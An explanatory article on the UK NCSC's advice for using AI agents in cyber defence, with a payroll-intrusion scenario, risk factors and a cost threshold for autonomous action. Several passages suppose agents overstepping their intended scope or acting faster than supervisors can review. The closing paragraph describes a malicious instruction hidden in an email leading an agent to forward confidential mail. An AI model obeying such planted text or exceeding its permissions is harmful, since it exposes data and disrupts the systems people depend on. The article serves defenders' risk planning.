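# The UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice on using agentic AI for cyber defence

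## What the NCSC published in September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *One does not simply defend agentically*, a blog post by Dave Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture. Chismon wrote it for defenders, the people who keep intruders out of an organisation's computers and deal with the ones who get in. The post discusses how they can use AI agents, which are systems that run on a language model, receive a goal and a set of tools, and choose and carry out the steps themselves.

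Chismon's main advice is to start with the jobs where a mistake would do the least harm. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, gives Chismon's example, which is having AI summarise threat intelligence (reports on who is attacking whom, and how) for human analysts. For other jobs, Chismon advises teams to judge the risk of automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. He thinks defenders cannot give AI the freedom that attackers give it, because a wrong move on a live system can cause the disruption they are trying to prevent. He also does not think organisations can rely on agentic defence yet. He warns them against sitting back until it arrives, and wants them to go on strengthening their defences by traditional means.

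The post is advice from an agency that is not a regulator, and companies do not have to follow it or explain why they did not. In 2025, Joseph Jarnecki of RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, described the NCSC as doing what it can within a "limited mandate", and listed issuing technical guidance first among its activities. A blog post also has less authority than the NCSC's formal guidance. Chismon offers a way of judging risk, but admits that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy remains an unsolved problem. He promised a research agenda on it, under the name "AI for Cyber Defence". The post was more than a personal opinion, however. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, put it at the top of his weekly reading list five days later, in *CTO at NCSC Summary* (2026).

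### The agency behind it

The NCSC is the public-facing cyber security arm of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. On its website, it describes its work as helping businesses, the public sector and individuals to protect the online services and devices they depend on. Its chief executive, Richard Horne (2024), gave its mission as "to make the UK the safest place to live and work online". The NCSC publishes guidance, takes reports of attacks and backs schemes such as Cyber Essentials, which certifies companies that have a basic set of protections in place.

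GCHQ belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the NCSC writes some of its AI guidance jointly with its counterparts in those countries. In June 2026 the alliance warned that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, could transform cyber attack and defence within months. By late September, Martin noted, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Chismon was therefore advising readers who had heard the warning but had seen little of the change it predicted. His post is cautious, but his agency wants the technology to work and was developing an agentic defence programme called Cyber Shield.

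### What a security team does all day

Larger organisations usually have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches the organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Smaller ones often pay an outside firm to do this. Detection software scans logs of sign-ins, program launches and network connections, and produces an alert when it finds a pattern that matches a known attack or departs from normal behaviour. Alerts far outnumber attacks, so analysts spend much of their time on triage, or deciding which alerts are real and which to handle first. Alerts that turn out not to be real attacks are called false positives, and they may make up nearly all of a night's queue.

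If the alert is real, the team turns to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading, for example by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Remediation, which comes next, is removing the attacker and repairing the weakness that let them in. Patching means installing the fixes that software makers release for flaws in their products, and it goes on whether or not there is an attack. A separate IT department often handles it and may have good reasons not to restart a server during working hours.

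The important distinction for automation is between triage and containment. Monitoring and triage consist almost entirely of reading data, while containment, remediation and patching change machines that other people are using.

### Scripts and agents

Security teams automated parts of this work long before language models. They usually use scripts, which are fixed lists of instructions that a computer runs the same way every time. For example, a script might lock any account after ten wrong passwords. An engineer can read the script beforehand and know what it will do. When something happens that its writer did not foresee, the script does nothing or the wrong thing, and an engineer can trace the fault to a particular line.

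An agent gets a goal, for example "find out whether this sign-in is legitimate", and access to tools such as a log search, the staff directory and perhaps the control panel for user accounts. The model picks a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step, until it judges the job finished. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes an agent as software that you give goals and access to, and that decides the steps itself. In May 2026, the NCSC wrote that such tools "can plan, make decisions and take actions on your behalf", in a description reprinted by New Business.

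This lets an agent pursue leads that nobody scripted, which is most of its appeal in an investigation, but it means that nobody can know in advance what the agent will do. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that an agent's actions are also harder to explain afterwards because it has so many behaviours and tools available. An agent differs from a script in that a model, rather than an engineer, selects the action. Speed is not the difference, since a script can lock an account in milliseconds.

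An agent can do only what its tools allow. If it can only search logs, it cannot lock anyone out, however badly it reasons. Whether an agent advises or acts therefore depends largely on the permissions its owners give it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another choice is how much a person is involved in each action. Heaton describes this with three terms from the NCSC's August 2026 guidance on securing agents. With a human in the loop, the agent proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts without human involvement. An agent can also be limited to making suggestions, which a person carries out.

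Under the August guidance, organisations should settle this first. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, this is because greater autonomy increases the potential impact if the agent malfunctions, reaches information it should not see or goes beyond its intended scope.

Being "on the loop" is the hardest of these positions to maintain, because supervision only works if the person can spot a bad action in time to stop it. Infosecurity Magazine lists this among the dangers of agents, since problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions. If an agent disables forty accounts in four seconds, the person watching is effectively out of the loop.

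A team can supervise the same agent more closely for some tasks than for others. For example, it can let the agent search logs unsupervised overnight but require a named person's approval before the agent disables an account. Chismon's advice to sort uses by risk and start with the low-risk ones depends on this.

### One suspicious login, from alert to repair

A hypothetical case shows where these choices arise. At 02:14 on a Thursday, someone signs in from Lisbon to the account of a payroll clerk in Leeds, using the correct password. The detection software raises an alert because the clerk had signed in from Leeds on Wednesday evening, too recently to have reached Lisbon.

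**Triage.** The analyst on night duty has to find out whether the clerk is using a service that disguises her location or someone has stolen her password. This requires checking where the clerk normally signs in, whether she has used this device before, and whether the network address has appeared in reports of earlier attacks. An agent can do all these checks and give the analyst half a page of findings. The agent only advises at this stage, so if its findings are wrong, the analyst may notice, and nothing on the network has changed.

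Someone then has to escalate the alert or close it. Letting the agent close alerts gives it its first chance to act in this scenario, although the task looks clerical. If it closes a real alert by mistake, nobody investigates the intruder in the payroll department, even though no system breaks.

**Investigation.** Suppose the analyst escalates, and the logs show that the account has set up a mailbox rule that forwards every message containing the word "invoice" to an outside address, and has then connected to the payroll server. An agent can piece this together from several systems and write out the timeline. It is still only reading data and advising the analyst.

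**Containment.** At this stage, the response begins to change accounts and systems. Someone can end the session and require a new sign-in, disable the account, or disconnect the payroll server from the network. Given the permissions, an agent could do any of these within seconds. If the alert is a false positive, the first option delays the clerk by a minute, and the second locks her out until someone restores the account. The third could leave several thousand people without their wages if it happens on the morning of a payroll run. But if the alert is real, the intruder keeps copying files while an analyst reads the timeline and looks for a manager who can authorise the shutdown.

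**Remediation.** The team resets the password, deletes the forwarding rule, removes any phone the intruder registered for approving sign-ins, and searches the other accounts for the same rule. An agent could list these steps for a person to carry out, or carry them out itself. Letting the agent act is quicker, but a hasty deletion can destroy evidence that investigators will want.

**Patching.** The investigation finds that the intruder stole the password through an old flaw in the company's VPN, the encrypted connection that staff use to work from home. The maker released a fix weeks ago. An agent could advise on the fix and test it on a copy of the system, or install it on the live system. Martin reports that one of Chismon's examples of a defensive mistake is a patch that takes down the VPN, which would stop this company's staff from working from home.

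Chismon suggests starting with summarising threat intelligence, which comes before any of this. It helps the analyst know which network addresses to suspect, and it doesn't touch any accounts or servers. The risk is low but not zero, because a poor summary can still mislead the analyst.

### Where the post falls among the NCSC's 2026 publications

The core of Chismon's September advice dates from May, when the NCSC and its Five Eyes partners told organisations in all sectors to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Chismon applied this principle to security teams and added the factors for judging how risky a task is.

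The agency's publications after September dwell more on the attacker. Chismon is himself a co-author of the November post on attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", and by December the NCSC was writing of a step change in what AI can do for an attacker. His September advice predates both. The main titles of the year are these, with the day where the NCSC or the press gives one:

- **Spring:** a joint post with the government's AI Security Institute on using AI to harden systems and detect threats, which the institute introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*.
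- **1 May:** *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, on getting ready for a surge of software fixes.
- **11 May:** *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities*, on the security considerations that such use brings.
- **15 May:** *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI*, a summary of the joint Five Eyes guidance.
- **7 July:** the plans for Cyber Shield, which SecurityWeek covered in *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).
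- **August:** interim guidance on managing the risks of agents, including the emergency shutdown in the headline of CIR Magazine's report.
- **21 September:** *One does not simply defend agentically*.
- **October:** *Introducing a new AI chapter in the NCSC research problem book*, which may be the research agenda that Chismon had promised.
- **Autumn:** *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of AI-enabled threats up to 2028.
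- **Autumn:** *Cyber Shield*, a chapter of the NCSC's Annual Review 2026 on agentic detection, analysis and response.
- **November:** *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, on defending against agentic attacks.
- **November:** *Cyber chief*, a warning that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.
- **December:** *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh, on how the progress of frontier models alters the risk for every organisation.

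## Why the NCSC says defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

Chismon's advice to begin with low-risk jobs rests on an argument about why AI agents suit attack better than defence. He opens with a maxim by Halvar Flake, a security researcher: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems." The argument that follows, as Martin reports it, has four premises and a conclusion:

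1. An attacker's problems are largely technical, so an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds.
2. Defensive work often gives no such signal.
3. An attack that goes wrong may simply fail, but a wrong defensive action hits a live system and can cause the outage that the defender was trying to prevent.
4. Because the possible damage is so large and success is so hard to measure, a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.
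5. Therefore defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

Chismon calls this conclusion "an inconvenient truth". Most of the argument is sound, with exceptions that matter for some kinds of work. The weakest step is the claim that a person must weigh every action, which is stronger than the earlier premises justify.

### Where the maxim comes from

Halvar Flake wrote in the abstract of his talk *Why We are Not Building a Defendable Internet* (Flake, 2017) that offensive problems are technical but "most defensive problems are political and organisational". The talk was a keynote at the Singapore meeting of Black Hat, a security conference. Flake is the pseudonym of Thomas Dullien, a reverse engineer (someone who works out how a program functions without its source code), who was working at Google when the conference announced him as a speaker (Black Hat, 2017).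 Saumil Shah, the other keynote speaker that year, later credited the talk with a blunter version, on a slide in *The Hand That Strikes, Also Blocks* (Shah, 2023), that attacks are a technical problem and defence is a political one.

Chismon writes "all" where Flake's abstract has "most". Flake's version is easier to defend because whether a program contains a certain flaw is a technical question, regardless of who asks it. Flake had already given a separate talk on technical measures that would make devices defendable, and had deliberately left the politics out of it.

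Flake used "politics" mostly to mean incentives. Sheridan (2017), in *Internet's Security Woes are Not All Technical*, reported that Flake complained businesses have little say in the design of the products they buy, and their security chiefs have even less. A security chief therefore buys a product that looks like a reasonable choice, because if it fails to stop an attack, "at least it's not your fault". Flake also thought companies reward the wrong work. They praise and promote employees for adding features, which give attackers more to target, but seldom for removing code.

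*Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) lists three of Chismon's examples from a security team's everyday work: getting the budget to replace an ageing server, persuading whoever runs the systems to find a time for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is sure what it might break. An agent can write the firewall rule, but it can't get the change approved. Breaking in is the attacker's whole job, whereas for the company under attack, security is "a cost of doing business" and competes with its other costs.

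### Why an agent needs to know when it has succeeded

The NCSC post gives a typical attacker's question: "Do I have an exploit for this vulnerability?" An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to break in. An agent can find out by writing one, running it, reading the error message, changing something and running it again. Most of the attempts can fail, as long as the agent recognises the one that works.

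Suppose each attempt by an attacker's AI agent has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. After 100 attempts, the agent has an 87% chance of having got in at least once. Success is also easy to confirm, because the target machine runs the agent's commands or the planted malware contacts the attacker's server. Stolen passwords are just as easy to check, since each one either opens the account or does not. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems, and Martin notes that they mostly did so by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

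In the case of the payroll clerk in Leeds, defenders need to know whether the intruder is gone. The team has reset her password and deleted the forwarding rule, and a week has passed without an alert. The team would see the same thing whether the intruder had left or had taken over a second account on the first night and was waiting. A working exploit is one event on one machine, but "the intruder is gone" is a claim about every account and machine, including any that the company's logs do not cover.

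An agent that tries, checks and retries does badly with a check like this. Suppose each clean-up has a 30% chance of removing the intruder, and the check misses a remaining intruder 30% of the time. If the agent repeats the clean-up until the check comes back clear, about four times in ten it will stop with the intruder still inside. The agent could try again, but a clear result gives it no reason to. The attacker's agent in the earlier example was much less likely to succeed on each attempt, but it could not mistake a failure for a success.

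The attacker's signal is not perfect either. Defenders can set up decoy servers, and an exploit that works on a decoy gives the same signal as one that works on a real server. Getting in is also only a step towards money or secrets. But each step usually has its own test, which is all an agent needs to keep going.

### Defensive work with a checkable result

Some defensive jobs have a clear success signal, and confirming a flaw in code is the best example. An agent that suspects a flaw can write an input that should trigger it and run the program in a sandbox, an environment that limits which systems and data the agent can reach. If the program crashes in the predicted way, the flaw is real. The agent can then write a fix, try the same input again and run the program's ordinary tests to see whether the fix broke anything. It can repeatedly try things and check the results, as an attacker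 can, without touching a live system.

Defenders can also get the clear feedback that attackers get by attacking their own systems. Dino Dai Zovi, who moved to defence after roughly two decades of offensive work, found that his sense of which attack paths were easy or hard helped him decide what to work on. When an agent breaks into its own company's network, it shows that the attack works. A failed attempt is less informative, because another attacker may know a method the agent did not try.

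These cases show that Chismon's argument doesn't apply to much of the work of finding and fixing flaws, at least until someone has to install the fix. His wording allows for this, since he writes only that defence "doesn't always have a clear success state". The cases do much less to weaken his point about live systems, because a fix that passes every test in a sandbox can still fail on a server that runs a dozen other programs. In August 2026 the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, warned in a letter that Whitehouse quoted that faster patching could itself create operational problems if firms' processes for change, testing and recovery could not adapt safely.

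The limit is clearest in containment. An agent that disconnects the payroll server can confirm within a second that the server is offline. It is harder for the agent to confirm that disconnecting the server was the right decision, which is what worries Chismon.

### What failure costs each side

The NCSC's later experience mostly supports the claim that attackers can tolerate failure. In November the agency described a series of incidents in which automated tools tried one internet-facing service after another. The tools were common and the weaknesses were not new. In a passage that Whitehouse quoted, the agency wrote that attackers could now work more quickly and persistently, and at low cost, using cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. Because each attempt costs little, attackers can keep going even when nearly all their attempts fail.

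Attackers also have less reason than defenders to supervise their agents. Some of the same attacks caused downtime for the victims, but an attacker does not have to care if an agent crashes someone else's server. If a defender's agent crashes a server, it disrupts the defender's own organisation.

Repeated action, which makes a mediocre attacking agent dangerous, also makes a fairly careful defensive agent risky. If each action on a live system has a 1% chance of breaking something important, an agent that takes 100 independent actions has a 63% chance of doing so at least once.

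Still, failure does have consequences for some attackers. Chismon's own list of technical questions includes how to avoid detection, which would not matter to an attacker if getting caught did no harm. Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, writes that attackers who use agentic frameworks "trade stealth for speed". A burst of failed attempts can alert the security team, which can then block the attacker's addresses and fix the weakness being attacked.

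How much this matters depends on the attacker. A criminal who is trying thousands of companies loses little when one of them notices, and can move on to the next. A state intelligence service that has spent a year getting into one ministry may lose its access if the ministry notices, and perhaps a secret exploit that it wanted to use elsewhere, so it has its own reasons to restrict what an agent can do. The objection therefore weakens Chismon's argument only a little for mass attacks, but rather more for espionage. An agent's noise also helps only those companies that notice it and act on it.

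A more serious gap is that the comparison includes the harm a defender does by acting wrongly but not the harm of waiting, such as the loss of files that the payroll intruder copies while the analyst looks for a manager. How much this matters depends on how fast attacks now move. Chismon's premise shows at most that a mistaken action can do serious harm, not that a slow decision would do less.

### Whether a person must weigh every action

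Chismon's last premise requires a person both to weigh each action and to answer for it, but people can answer for actions they did not weigh individually. When a script locks accounts after ten wrong passwords, nobody weighs each lockout, but the engineer and manager who approved the rule answer for what it does. A company could do something similar with an agent by deciding in advance that it may, for example, end a suspicious session but not disable an account.

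Advance approval covers less for an agent than for a script, because the manager giving it cannot review everything the agent might do. Good records partly make up for this by helping someone answer for actions that nobody approved individually, although they do not prevent bad ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, interviewed experts for an earlier study of autonomous cyber defence. One of the requirements it drew from those interviews was auditability, meaning that a system should log its decisions and the reasons for them so that people can review them afterwards.

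The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise, that a person must decide what the agent may do without asking and answer for the result. This premise also fits the rest of the post better, because the five factors Chismon gives for judging the risk of automating a task would have little point if a person had to approve everything. It supports a milder conclusion, that defenders can let agents act alone in some places but must choose those places beforehand, which attackers need not do.

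### How the question becomes organisational

Once a person has to set the limits, a company must decide who. Suppose that at 02:40 an agent recommends disconnecting the payroll server. The analyst on duty may be technically able to do it, but probably has no authority to delay several thousand people's wages. The payroll manager knows what harm an interruption would do but cannot judge the evidence of an attack. The IT department runs the server and will have to restore it. If the server stays connected, somebody is accepting the risk of theft on the company's behalf, even if nobody has said so. Whichever decision is made, someone has to explain it to the board if it turns out badly.

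A better model could improve the recommendation, but it would not settle who has the authority to act on it. Chismon jokes that some board members would hardly distinguish an attacker who takes down the company's systems from a defender who does it by mistake, "except that the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone".

In June, the Five Eyes agencies had also told company leaders, in *The AI shift in cyber risk*, that cyber risk is a core business risk and a leadership responsibility, and that they should reassess long-standing trade-offs. Some evidence suggests that unclear responsibility already leaves systems exposed. Krell, a critic of Cyber Shield quoted by CPO Magazine in July, cited a government-commissioned study of the routers and switches between office networks and industrial equipment. According to the study, these devices routinely go unpatched because neither of the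 two teams involved claims to own them. An AI agent could probably install the patches, but neither team could authorise it to do so.

The obstacle may be less organisational than the maxim implies. Chismon himself describes safe autonomous action as an unsolved problem that needs research, and part of that problem is technical. Boards hesitate partly because the technology is unreliable, and they would find it much easier to give an agent authority if it could reliably tell a real intruder from a clerk on holiday and predict what disconnecting a server would break. Better technology would probably shrink the organisational problem but not remove it, since someone would still have to own the router.

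Flake argued that security chiefs protect themselves first, and an agent that causes an outage is much harder to explain away than a product that misses an attack. A security chief might therefore hold an agent back even when letting it act would reduce total harm to the company. To the extent that fear of blame stops defenders, Chismon has explained why they do not use AI freely but has not shown that they should not. The remedy would then be for the board to agree beforehand which mistakes it will tolerate. Chismon's points about success signals and live systems, which do not depend on blame, make the stronger case for caution.

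### What to do in the meantime

Chismon writes that building agentic defence that organisations can rely on "will take time, effort, and research". The NCSC has been similarly careful about its own programme, Cyber Shield. Futurescot reported that when the agency announced it in July, it set out a "vision" of how agentic AI could be used. Neither position rules out agents that act alone in future.

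Until then he wants organisations to keep improving their security "the traditional way". The NCSC pressed this harder in November, when it blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit their longstanding weaknesses, and called for urgent investment in resilience. Organisations that follow this advice still face the obstacles Chismon describes, because replacing an old server takes a budget and patching it takes agreed downtime. But neither needs new technology, and as Heaton points out, a company director can approve either in an afternoon.

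## How to choose which defensive actions to automate first

Most of a security team's work falls between summarising threat intelligence, which Chismon suggests as a low-risk start, and actions that could do serious damage. In another example Martin reports, a change to a firewall rule breaks a business function. Chismon's five factors help a company choose which of the jobs in between to automate first.

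All five factors concern the harm a mistake could do, so they are a good guide to which actions are safe to automate. They are much less help in deciding which actions are worth automating, because that also depends on how likely an alert is to be real and how much the company saves by responding early.

### Five questions about a mistake

The factors overlap, so it helps to turn each into a question. The questions below are based on the factors' names and use examples from the payroll case. They are not the NCSC's own definitions.

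- **Reach:** How many systems, accounts or people does the action affect? Ending the payroll clerk's session affects one account, while a firewall rule can affect everyone whose traffic crosses the firewall.
- **Impact:** How badly does a mistake hurt each of them? Having to sign in again costs the clerk a minute, but a disabled account could cost her a morning.
- **Criticality:** How much does the organisation depend on the thing affected? Disconnecting a training server hardly matters, but disconnecting the payroll server on payday does.
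- **Predictability:** Can the team tell beforehand what will happen? This depends both on what the agent will choose to do and on how the company's systems will respond.
- **Reversibility:** How quickly and completely can someone undo the action? An administrator can restore a disabled account in minutes, but nobody can restore a deleted log that has no backup.

Heaton's paraphrase of the NCSC's advice on where it is safe to start fits this reading. He describes tasks where the tool advises a person instead of changing systems itself, works on a bounded set of systems, and does nothing that would be hard to undo. The bounded set limits the tool's reach, and the advisory role limits the direct impact of its mistakes.

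The NCSC's earlier advice on agents, according to Information Security Buzz, was to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency gains until standards and security tools improve. Reversibility is the easiest of the five to overrate, though, because undoing an action does not always undo its consequences. If an agent disables an administrator's account halfway through a database repair, a colleague can restore the account in a minute, but the administrator may still have to start the repair again.

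Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, asks only two questions about each kind of action an agent takes: how much harm a mistake would do, and whether someone can undo it. The first question roughly covers reach, impact and criticality. His example is an agent that removes phishing messages from staff mailboxes. It can safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion can permanently remove a legitimate message. A company that assessed only the agent as a whole would have to judge reading and deleting together.

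### Where to find candidates

The NCSC helped to write a long list of possible tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) first published it on 27 May, and a joint edition followed on 12 August. The New Zealand agency's page for that edition, NCSC-NZ's *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* (2026), names the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK as co-authors, which is the Five Eyes without the United States. The agencies sort the work of security into six functions. These are some of the uses listed under each in the May text, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026):

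- **Govern**, or directing and overseeing security: find places where business units rate the same risk differently, examine suppliers' security practices, and answer staff questions about policy.
- **Identify**, or knowing what the organisation has and what threatens it: find machines that nobody monitors, and rank patches by severity, by whether an exploit exists and by what an attack would do to operations.
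- **Protect**, or putting safeguards in place: scan source code for flaws, and find accounts that have no owner or more access than they need.
- **Detect**, or noticing attacks: compare network traffic with its normal pattern, and separate suspicious activity from legitimate activity.
- **Respond**, or dealing with an attack: combine alerts, logs and other evidence into one account of the incident, draft updates for executives, propose containment in uncertain cases, and run several playbooks (prepared sets of response steps) at once.
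- **Recover**, or returning to normal: plan the order in which to restore systems, check restored systems against a known good state, and start automated recovery, with a person approving anything destructive or irreversible.

Nearly every task under the first four functions produces a finding or a recommendation, and almost all the tasks that change live systems are under Respond and Recover. A team that follows Chismon's advice can therefore automate many tasks before it lets an agent change a live system. Code review is a good early candidate. In one of the Australian centre's scenarios, an AI tool finds that a new feature stores user input without checking it properly, and the developer corrects the code before release. A false positive would have wasted some of the developer's time.

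Tasks that only read data still differ in risk. In another scenario, a model has broad access to a company's system designs, account permissions and known weaknesses, so that the company's red team (staff who attack their own organisation to test it) can look for routes an attacker might take. The model changes nothing, but it produces a list of good ways to break into the company, which would be damaging if it leaked. For a reading task, "reach" should include the data the agent can see.

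Two of the guidance's rules are also hard to reconcile if read literally. The Australian centre wants a person to approve "high impact or state-changing actions", and also wants organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Isolating a laptop changes its state, so the first rule would require a person to approve it every time, and the second rule would permit almost nothing. The sensible solution is to count advance approval as approval, at least for low-impact actions. The list of tasks under Respond supports this, since running several playbooks at machine speed would be impossible if a person had to approve each step. The centre asks for human oversight of the high-impact decisions.

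How predictable a task is depends partly on how narrowly the team defines it. In separate guidance on agents, the Australian Cyber Security Centre writes that agentic AI can automate "repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks". "Deal with suspicious sign-ins" is repetitive but not well defined, because it could lead to anything from a note in a log to a company-wide password reset. A narrower task, such as "end the session and require a new sign-in", is both repetitive and well defined.

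### Six actions compared

The table below applies the five factors to six actions at the imaginary company that employs the payroll clerk in Leeds. The ratings are illustrative, and another company would rate some actions differently. Low ratings are safer for reach, impact and criticality, while high ratings are safer for predictability and reversibility.

| Action | Reach | Impact of a mistake | Criticality | Predictability | Reversibility |
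|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a threat report | Low: the analysts who read it | Low | Low | Medium | High, until someone acts on it |
| Add context to an alert | Low: one alert | Low, unless an analyst closes a real alert | Low | Medium | High, until someone closes the alert |
| Isolate one laptop | Low: one employee | Medium | Low for most staff | High | High |
| Disable an administrator's account | Medium: every system that person runs | Medium | High | Medium | Medium: quick to restore, but work in progress may suffer |
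| Change a firewall rule | High: all traffic that matches the rule | High | High | Low | Medium: quick once someone has traced the fault |
| Patch the VPN | High: everyone working from home | High | High | Medium, after a test | Low: removing the patch may take hours |

Based on these ratings, the company would automate summaries and alert context first, try laptop isolation next, and still require a person to approve the remaining actions.

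Summarising reports is a better task to automate first than isolating laptops, because a summary can affect a live system only through an analyst. Isolation is riskier overall, even though its effects are more predictable. It does little more than cut the laptop's connection to everything except the security team's tools, while a summary can go wrong in many ways, some of them hard to notice.

Some ratings depend on the target as much as on the action. "Isolate one laptop" has low criticality if the laptop belongs to a typical office worker, but the company should rate it much higher if the laptop belongs to the only person who can release the monthly wages, or controls a machine on a factory floor. A usable permission therefore needs a list of exceptions, and to write one, somebody has to know what each laptop is for. Many companies do not keep a record of this, and finding unmonitored machines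 (under Identify) may have to come before isolating them.

Averaging the five ratings would be a mistake, because one very bad rating can be enough to require a person's approval. Deleting one log file, for example, would get a good average because it has a narrow reach and disturbs nobody, but it may destroy the only record of how an intruder got in.

A risky action often includes safe steps that an agent can do. For example, an agent could find every VPN server that needs a patch, test the patch on a copy and draft the change request, leaving only the installation for a person to approve. The company then gets most of the benefit of automation without letting the agent change the VPN, provided that preparation caused most of the delay. It gets very little if the delay came from waiting three weeks for someone to agree to downtime.

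### When acting at once pays

The ratings rank actions by risk but do not show when a risk is worth taking. A simple calculation can help. Suppose an agent receives an alert and can either act immediately or leave the decision to an analyst. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *B* the loss the company avoids if the agent acts immediately instead of waiting for the analyst's decision, and *C* the loss it suffers if the agent acts on a false alert.

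If the alert is real, acting at once saves *B*. If it is false, acting at once costs *C*. On average, then, acting at once pays when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If isolating the laptop wrongly costs £200 in lost work and isolating it promptly saves £20,000 when the intruder is real, the threshold is 200 / 20,200, or about 1%. The agent should therefore isolate the laptop even if the alert is very probably false. If a firewall change that would cut off the company's ordering system costs £500,000 when wrong and saves £1,000,000 when right, the threshold is 33%. The firewall change could save fifty times as much as isolating the laptop, but the agent needs far better evidence to justify it, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *C* to *B*.

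The relevant *p* is the share of real attacks among the alerts the agent would act on, and it can be much lower than the agent's accuracy. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts are real, and the agent flags nine of them along with 50 of the 990 false ones. It has judged about 95% of the alerts correctly, but only nine of the 59 it flagged are real, so *p* is about 15%.

With about 15% of its flags correct, the agent is easily accurate enough to be allowed to isolate laptops, but not nearly accurate enough to be allowed to change the firewall. Isolating all 59 flagged laptops would save £180,000 and cost £10,000, whereas each firewall change would lose the company about £270,000 on average. To reach the 33% threshold for firewall changes while still catching nine real attacks, the agent would have to cut its false flags from 50 to 18.

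*B* depends on how soon an analyst would review the alert. Suppose, as a simplification, that the intruder does damage at a steady £20,000 an hour. If an analyst will look at the alert within six minutes, acting at once saves £2,000 and the threshold for isolating the laptop rises to 9%. If nobody will look for eight hours, acting at once saves £160,000 and the threshold falls to about 0.1%. A company could reasonably let an agent isolate laptops overnight and require approval during office hours. It could also hire another night analyst, which would make automation less valuable.

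Four of Chismon's factors change *C*. Wider reach, greater impact and greater criticality raise it, and so does poor reversibility, because the harm continues until someone undoes the action. Poor predictability leaves a team not knowing what *C* is, because it cannot foresee what the action will do, and the usual result may be a poor estimate of the average.

For example, suppose a wrong firewall change usually costs £2,000, but one in twenty breaks something that nobody knew depended on the old rule and costs £2 million. The average cost is then about £102,000. If *B* is £100,000, a team that uses the usual cost would set its threshold at 2%, but the correct threshold, based on the average cost, is about 50%. A team that has made ten wrong changes has a 60% chance of never having seen a £2 million failure, so it may not realise that 2% is too low.

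The rule treats a loss of £1,000,000 as exactly ten times as bad as a loss of £100,000, which is wrong for a company that would survive only the smaller one. It also treats *p* as fixed, but an attacker who learns that a certain alert makes the agent isolate a laptop can set off that alert on purpose, so that the agent causes the disruption. Most companies also won't know *B* or *C* to within a factor of two. For laptops this hardly matters, since doubling *C* and halving *B* raises the threshold only from 1% to about 4%. The same errors would raise the firewall threshold from 33% to 67%, which could easily reverse the decision.

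The rule is most useful for finding actions where a rough guess is enough. If the answer depends on exact figures, the company should probably leave the decision to a person until it knows more.

### Where low risk can mislead

None of the five factors measures *p* or *B*. A company that ranks tasks by the five factors alone will put the safest at the top, including some that are hardly worth automating. If an analyst spends half an hour a day reading threat reports, a perfect summary can save at most that half hour. The Australian centre suggests that buyers ask whether an AI product measurably improves how quickly or accurately their teams decide, because AI that "only adds information can increase workload and risk". It also points out that finding vulnerabilities does not improve security unless somebody fixes them.

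Of the two safest actions in the table, adding context to alerts is probably the better one to automate first. If the team gets 300 alerts a day and an agent saves four minutes on each, it saves 20 hours of work a day. Adding context is only slightly riskier than summarising reports.

Still, a task with little direct benefit can be worth automating for what the team learns from it. For a few months, an agent can recommend which laptops to isolate, without being able to isolate them, while analysts decide each case as usual. The company can then estimate *p* from its own alerts, at almost no risk, by comparing the agent's recommendations with what the analysts eventually found. The Australian centre advises organisations to test AI tools in their own environment before using them in production, and not to rely on vendors' claims or demonstrations.

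People learn much less about *C* from such a trial, because they only discover what a wrong action breaks when someone takes it. Even live experience is a weak test for rare disasters, as the ten wrong firewall changes showed. So while a clean record is good evidence for letting an agent isolate more laptops, it is rather poor evidence for letting it change firewall rules.

#### Harmless steps that add up

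Rating actions one at a time also misses how they interact. Suppose one agent lowers the priority of foreign sign-ins by staff who travel often, and another closes low-priority alerts that show no new activity for a day. Each rule is reasonable and would get a good rating, but together they would close the alert about an intruder who signs in from abroad with a frequent traveller's password and then does nothing for a day.

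In the Australian centre's red team scenario, the model finds that an attacker could combine a harmless-looking misconfiguration, excessive permissions and a minor software flaw to gain higher privileges. Each would have been near the bottom of the company's list of fixes. A team could review an agent's permissions in the same way, by asking what the worst result would be if the agent used all of them in sequence.

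Permissions to read and send email are a common example. Zeltser quotes advice from OWASP, a software security non-profit, that a tool for summarising email should not be able to send or delete it. Reading a confidential message is harmless if the agent can show its summary only to the mailbox's owner. If the agent can also send email, a mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a message could make it forward the contents to a stranger.

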